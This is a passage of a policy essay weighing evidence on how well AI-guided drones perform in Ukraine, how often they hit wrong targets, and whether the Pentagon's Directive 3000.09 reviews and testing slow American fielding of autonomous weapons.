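Steckler, who has served as a US Army aviation officer, concluded in August 2026 that most FPV drones were still only as effective as their pilots. He reports that image-recognition software detects familiar types of equipment and people reasonably well, but that the models usually fitted to drones have mostly stopped improving on the leading tests. The best detection models that can run on a small onboard computer perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about images might assess a situation better, but they run far too slowly on a drone.

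Decoys and disguises make targets harder for autonomous systems to recognize. US Marines once avoided detection by an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees. Collecting more data doesn't always help, because fixing one fault can create another. When developers trained driverless cars on records of crashes, the cars swerved so violently to avoid collisions that they crashed more often.

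Most of these limits affect drones that must find and judge their own targets. Such a drone must tell a soldier from a civilian, or a working vehicle from a destroyed one, which would have mattered constantly in Jajcay's sector. Terminal guidance avoids much of this problem because the pilot has already made the judgment. Steckler's findings are therefore compatible with a large gain from terminal guidance, but they are good reason not to treat that gain as evidence that drones can choose targets. A weapon comes under the Pentagon's senior review mainly because it chooses its own targets.

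Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting. Steckler takes this as a sign that people still outperform the fully autonomous systems available. It is weaker evidence about terminal guidance, since drones with that feature also need pilots. If one person could run a whole swarm, Ukraine would presumably need fewer pilots, but in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". He sells drone autonomy, so he had little to gain by playing it down. One Ukrainian system lets a single pilot manage dozens of drones, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site. It automates launching, navigating and hovering about a mile from the target while the drones wait for instructions.

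### The Bumblebee

DroneXL summarises an investigation by C.J. Chivers of the New York Times, who spent 18 months reporting from Ukrainian front lines, test ranges and drone workshops. Chivers obtained a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter backed by Eric Schmidt, which advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent under autonomous terminal guidance. This is close to the CSIS figure, but it comes from the seller, and CSIS also relied partly on manufacturers.

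The individual attacks are more informative. In January 2025 a Bumblebee flying autonomously stopped a Russian supply truck behind the front. In April two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection. The vehicle kept moving after the first hit, until the second drone disabled it. Under CSIS's definition both drones probably succeeded, though the first did not stop the vehicle.

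The best evidence that the Bumblebee resists jamming comes from Russia. A Russian drone centre examined a downed one and reported that it could operate in "total radio silence". A month later, another Russian analyst wrote that there were no effective countermeasures and that he expected none soon. Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv said that shooting the drones down was the only sure way to stop them. These sources had no product to sell, although an analyst who wants his own army to react may exaggerate. None of them could say how often the Bumblebee reached its target, since they mostly saw the ones that arrived.

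Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), another summary of Chivers's reporting, adds that developers and soldiers said the new weapons were brittle, had short battery lives and were often less precise than a skilled pilot. An AI-guided drone may therefore be more likely than a piloted one to reach its target, but less likely to hit the target's weak spot.

Other companies have supplied far more of this equipment than the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, has provided front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules, according to DroneXL. By the summer of 2025, its software could finish an attack from 2 kilometres away, up from 400 metres, which lets a pilot hand over control well outside the range of a portable jammer. The company keeps a list of confirmed hits on artillery, trucks, radars and tanks, but no one can calculate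 a success rate from it without the number of launches.

### The 2026 campaign against supply lines

The American military journalist David Axe gives the most direct reply to Jajcay in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). He grants that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time but argues that AI terminal guidance has since "largely solved" the jamming problem. By his account, short-range FPV drones began getting this guidance on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, larger fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. Axe thinks these larger drones may prove decisive.

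He is probably right that Jajcay's experience is out of date. But "largely solved" is harder to accept for FPV drones, because 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026 still trailed a fibre-optic cable. Units may have chosen cables because guidance modules were scarce or because the software was not good enough, and the 70 percent figure does not show which.

*Ukraine's Forces Launch Hornets at the Russians en Masse*, a Russian-language report by the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal (2026), puts the number of Hornet launches at more than 10,000 in three months. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone that also comes from Schmidt's companies. Stanovych (2026), in *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar*, describes a strike on what was probably a $100 million radar 120 kilometres behind the front. In late October, Safronov (2026), in *HORNET Drones of 3rd Assault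 Brigade Destroyed Russian Mi-8 Helicopter*, reported that Hornets had destroyed a helicopter dozens of kilometres behind the lines.

With that many launches, though, Ukraine would have some spectacular hits at almost any success rate. If 5 percent of 10,000 Hornets reached their targets, it would have 500 successes, enough for several videos a day, and at 75 percent it would have 7,500. A list of destroyed equipment doesn't show which rate is right, though cheap drones that destroy a $100 million radar may be worth buying at either one.

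It is also unclear how much of the campaign depends on AI. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, visited a regiment whose heavy attack drones connect by satellite internet to operators in control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine. This link keeps pilots in contact at long range, which removes some of the need for autonomy. Korshak (2026), in the Kyiv Post article *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, credited better drones for the campaign's progress but concluded that "it comes down to the pilots". Farrell found Ukrainian drones hunting Russian supply vehicles every day, which is strong evidence that long-range drones are useful, but warned that the advantage was not permanent. Measuring what AI adds would require comparing flights with the software on and off, in similar weather and against similar targets.

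### How often the drones hit the wrong thing

A success rate measures how often drones reach the targets their pilots chose, including any the pilots chose wrongly. Suppose a pilot launches one drone at each of 100 targets and has misidentified 2 of them. At a 15 percent success rate, the drones would hit 0.3 wrong targets on average, and at 75 percent they would hit 1.5. Wrong targets make up 2 percent of hits in both cases, but the more reliable drones hit more of them. All of those mistaken strikes would probably count as successes. Software that chooses targets itself could have a higher or lower error rate than the pilot, and the success rate would not show which.

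CSIS gives no error rate alongside its 70 to 80 percent figure, and Jajcay gives none for his team. Ukraine can measure some of these errors. According to CSIS, an AI team in the defence ministry keeps a separate collection of images, including tanks under camouflage and netting, to test how often recognition software raises a false alarm. CSIS quotes a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent for a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, but gives no equivalent for the drones that attack people.

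The remaining evidence is testimony. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "you have to take into account that it can make mistakes". Steckler describes a front "rife with friendly fire" and radio interference because hundreds of systems operate there at once, but he does not say how much of the friendly fire involves AI. The drone losses to Ukrainian jammers that Jajcay counts are also a form of friendly fire, but much less harmful than a drone attacking its own side.

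The shift to attacking supply lines may make mistakes more likely. A tank is almost certainly military, but trucks and vans on a road far behind the front may be carrying ammunition or groceries. Software can correctly recognise a van without determining whether it is a lawful target. With terminal guidance, the pilot still has to make that judgment through the camera, perhaps over a poor connection.

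Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that drones in one test were allowed to select and kill targets without human oversight (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and officially Ukraine does not field such weapons.

The evidence about Russia is stronger. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found enough onboard computing power to run AI software, but no communication equipment that an operator could have used to control them. The lack of communication equipment is better evidence than the computing power, because without it nobody could have approved the final target during the flight. Bondar also cites the drones' behaviour in combat, including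 independent target selection.

She writes that Russia has kept developing and using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The V2U is the war's best-documented case of a drone choosing its own targets, but without the number of flights and casualties, her account is not enough to calculate an error rate either.

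## Whether Ukraine's speed can be copied in the United States

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that it has since done so in as little as two weeks. That is the fastest case, not the average, but the typical wait has clearly fallen a lot. Whether the Pentagon could get the same result by cutting its own reviews depends on what else made Ukraine fast.

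### What made Ukraine fast

A two-week approval makes sense if a failed system is easy to replace. Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of being sent technology that fails at the front. The soldier answered, "We do not care about this at all. If something goes bad ..." A unit can take that attitude when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and many other models are available. Ukraine still tests its drones, but front-line units now do much of the testing by using them.

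This works well for faults a pilot can see, such as a drone losing its signal and crashing, but poorly for finding a drone that occasionally attacks the wrong target, because the unit may never learn what the drone hit. Steckler thinks the soldier's reasoning holds for cheap drones with a human operator, but he does not extend it to fully autonomous weapons, where a failure can do more harm.

American drones are much more expensive to replace. Ukrainian manufacturers use cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its weapons. One drone maker claimed that building in America is "literally 100 times more expensive" for this reason. That sounds like an exaggeration, but wages alone make a large difference. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

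Ukrainian companies can also test what they build in a nearby war. Several expensive American systems did badly when they first arrived in Ukraine. Some American firms, including Eric Schmidt's, then improved their drones by developing and testing them on the battlefield. In peacetime, the Pentagon can offer a company that experience only by sending it to a war the United States isn't fighting.

Some of Ukraine's speed came from letting soldiers decide what they needed. Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to coordinate their drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It grew one application at a time as units asked for more. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande contrast this with the Pentagon's habit of starting with a grand concept and spending years pushing it down to users. Delta predates Russia's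 full-scale invasion by six years, so the wartime cuts in approval times cannot explain how it began.

The danger to the country also pushed Ukraine's leaders to accept new drones. Defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that the leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked low-tech. The leaders relented when the alternative was losing more territory.

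Light review was probably necessary for Ukraine's speed, because a company that improves its software every few weeks gains little if each version takes a year to approve. But an American brigade with a two-week approval process would still have expensive drones and no way to test them in combat.

### Why Replicator fell short

The Pentagon has already tried to buy cheap drones in bulk without changing its rules on AI weapons. Its Replicator program was supposed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, attack drones from the American company AeroVironment that cost roughly $100,000 each. At that price, the 2,000 drones that Kallenborn budgeted at $40 million would cost $200 million.

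Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause, but they mostly described problems with contracting. Hicks had not asked for new money, so the funding came through the armed services, and her team had to use the services' existing contracting arrangements. A committee from the services picked the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and the other for the munition it carries. Steckler also blames America's weak manufacturing base.

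The two officials do not mention review of AI weapons in this account. They are a small sample, and people who ran a disappointing programme have a reason to blame the system around them. But the choice of the Switchblade 600 drone supports their account. According to Just Security, a human operator flew earlier versions for most of the attack and gave up control only in the final dive. That makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon, which does not need the Pentagon's senior review.

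The Switchblade also illustrates the risk of testing too little. Steckler attributes its struggles in Ukraine to limits in its initial testing, which left it unprepared for Russian jamming. Hegseth's supporters could answer that no American test range would have reproduced that jamming, and that only combat exposed the fault. They may be right, but that is an argument for more realistic tests and faster corrections, because the Pentagon would have bought the same drone if it had skipped the tests.

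One American drone reached combat quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, the military was flying it in combat against Iran. The military used a purchasing programme that dated from 2022, and the Pentagon had not yet revised Directive 3000.09. LUCAS is only one drone, and it copied a proven design, but it shows that speed is possible under the existing rules.

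The Pentagon has since tried to fix several of the problems that held Replicator back. It has put single executives in charge of whole families of weapons and abolished its slow formal process for setting requirements. The Autonomous Warfare Command continues this effort, and Vincent describes its aim as combining scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. But a single office does not guarantee speed. The F-35 fighter has had one since 2001, and Steckler notes that the programme still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

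### What the senior review covers

The Department of Defense's directive requires two rounds of senior approval for most autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it.

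The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation. It also exempts some weapons that select their own targets. For example, a ship or base may use an operator-supervised system to shoot down incoming missiles, because a human could not approve each shot in time.

If the US Army bought ordinary Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance tomorrow, officials would therefore only have to document why the exemption applied. Drones that a pilot steers all the way may fall outside the directive, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives wire-guided ones as an example. This exclusion probably covers plain fibre-optic drones. One such drone, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points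 ahead of the runner-up.

The exemption is less certain for drones with more capable software. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which could apparently carry out a whole attack by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. Whether such a drone needs senior review depends on the modes its makers and users intend it to have. An official in a hurry could avoid the review by calling the drone semi-autonomous, while a cautious one could seek approval it doesn't need.

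The review could seriously delay a drone that does choose its own targets. A new version must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, its intended targets or the countermeasures it is expected to face differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. If three senior officials had to approve every major update, the drone would fall behind the enemy's jamming and decoys, unless the officials had approved a broad range of changes at the start.

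There seems to be no public data on how long a senior review takes. Before 2023, even starting one could be difficult. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, and that the 2023 version added the procedure.

### The years that ordinary testing takes

Advocates of faster fielding can reasonably reply that a drone exempt from the senior review still has to meet the Pentagon's other requirements. American law requires weapons to undergo field tests under realistic combat conditions. The directive requires rigorous testing of semi-autonomous weapons too, including tests of changes made after the initial operational trials.

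The Fire Scout, the US Navy's unmanned helicopter, shows how long it can take to field a drone in the United States. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but it was not cleared for operations until 2019. After accidents and upgrades, the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up. Steckler attributes the six years between flight and clearance to continuous development as well as safety and operational assessments, so testing was only part of the delay.

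Rushing can also delay a weapon by years. The THAAD missile-defence system began testing in 1995 and failed repeatedly. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first system entered service in 2008.

Much of the slowness has nothing to do with weapons reviews. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. It also spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, although some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat because they had better aircraft. The Ukrainian soldier Steckler interviewed could stop using a bad drone, but American officers had no good way to report that the Shadow was failing. The Army rewarded them for persisting with it, and in 2021 named a squadron Steckler served in its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment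 to the pairing.

Removing reviews would not fix that, although delay does cause harm. During the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, hundreds of Americans died because mine-resistant vehicles arrived years late. Steckler expects a major war with China to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles, but he warns that this may happen too late. The United States would still lack factories, troops trained to use the drones, and Chinese-made components.

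Bondar and Mande also reject waiting, writing that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement involving its autonomous drones. But they want the United States to learn through training and exercises that it controls, with systematic evaluation of how the AI behaves and where it fails. They blame American slowness on how the Pentagon organises its efforts. They also want to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that selects targets and commands other weapons.

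This kind of learning needs testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting them. In May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its operational testing office. Two former directors of the office warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request proposed another cut, this time of two-thirds.

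Under the directive, the armed services test their own weapons, while the office sets standards and checks the results for programmes under its oversight. The cuts keep the testing requirement but remove many of the people who can tell whether the services have met it. Approval could become faster because the checks are less thorough. Programmes could equally wait longer for approval, the delay that Bendett and Pinelis wanted to avoid by hiring more testers.

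### Whose lives are at risk

Ukraine has a strong moral case for accepting unreliable drones. A Ukrainian soldier, describing how his unit had survived, told Steckler, "We only stand thanks to drone pilots." Steckler grants that when a nation is fighting to survive, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon.

Ukrainians also suffer much of the harm if their drones are fielded too late or too early. They lose soldiers and territory when drones come late, and many of the civilians near the front whom unreliable drones could hit are their own citizens. The United States usually fights abroad, so many of the people its weapons endanger by mistake are foreigners who had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

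A week after President Trump ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in the countries that host them (Gallego 2026). After such an incident, an ally might restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The United States depends on other governments' permission to fight at long range, whereas Ukraine can fight from its own territory.

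Gallego also worried that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, so that an ally would expel American forces. He gave no example of anyone attempting this, and he asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility. The incentive is plausible, though, because an adversary that cannot destroy an American base might still be able to get it closed this way.

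He made a different objection to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, arguing that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Steckler likewise warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could lower the threshold for using force. This risk matters a great deal for a country that can decide whether to fight, but hardly at all for Ukraine, which was invaded.

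Reviewing autonomous drones would not remove all these dangers. During the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab, killing more than 175 children and teachers. According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. A drone with perfect terminal guidance would have hit the same building. Bondar and Mande's proposal that reviews cover targeting software is relevant because even a carefully reviewed weapon can hit the wrong target if the target list is wrong.

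The best argument that the risks are comparable is that the United States may one day face a war as dangerous as Ukraine's. A military that waits until then to accept risk could lose before it adapts. That risk justifies buying drones now, training with them and accepting that many will crash. It gives much less reason to accept mistaken attacks on people in peacetime or in a limited war, when the country's survival is not at stake.

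### The revision of the directive

The revision that alarmed Gallego could loosen or strengthen the rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set the 90-day deadline for the update and told the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. He wanted officials to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also told them to ensure that military AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, a new AI test range.

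The deadline was 3 September. No revision appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official under Biden, was less worried than Gallego. In his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations assessment written with Nguyen, Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He had expected an update and thought it sensible, given how fast the technology was moving, but said everything depended on what it contained. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He doubted whether the White House would follow its own language on accountability, and he wanted Congress to put human judgment over the use of force into law.

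The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets the military field autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them. It does not guarantee that a human operator will be in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

In June, members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, including its Republican majority, backed a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and to give operators ways to supervise and stop them. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which might eventually provide the kind of error rates that are missing for Ukraine's drones. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

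Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so it could not waive the review if the review were written into law. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. It would also make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, even though the office faces a proposed budget cut.
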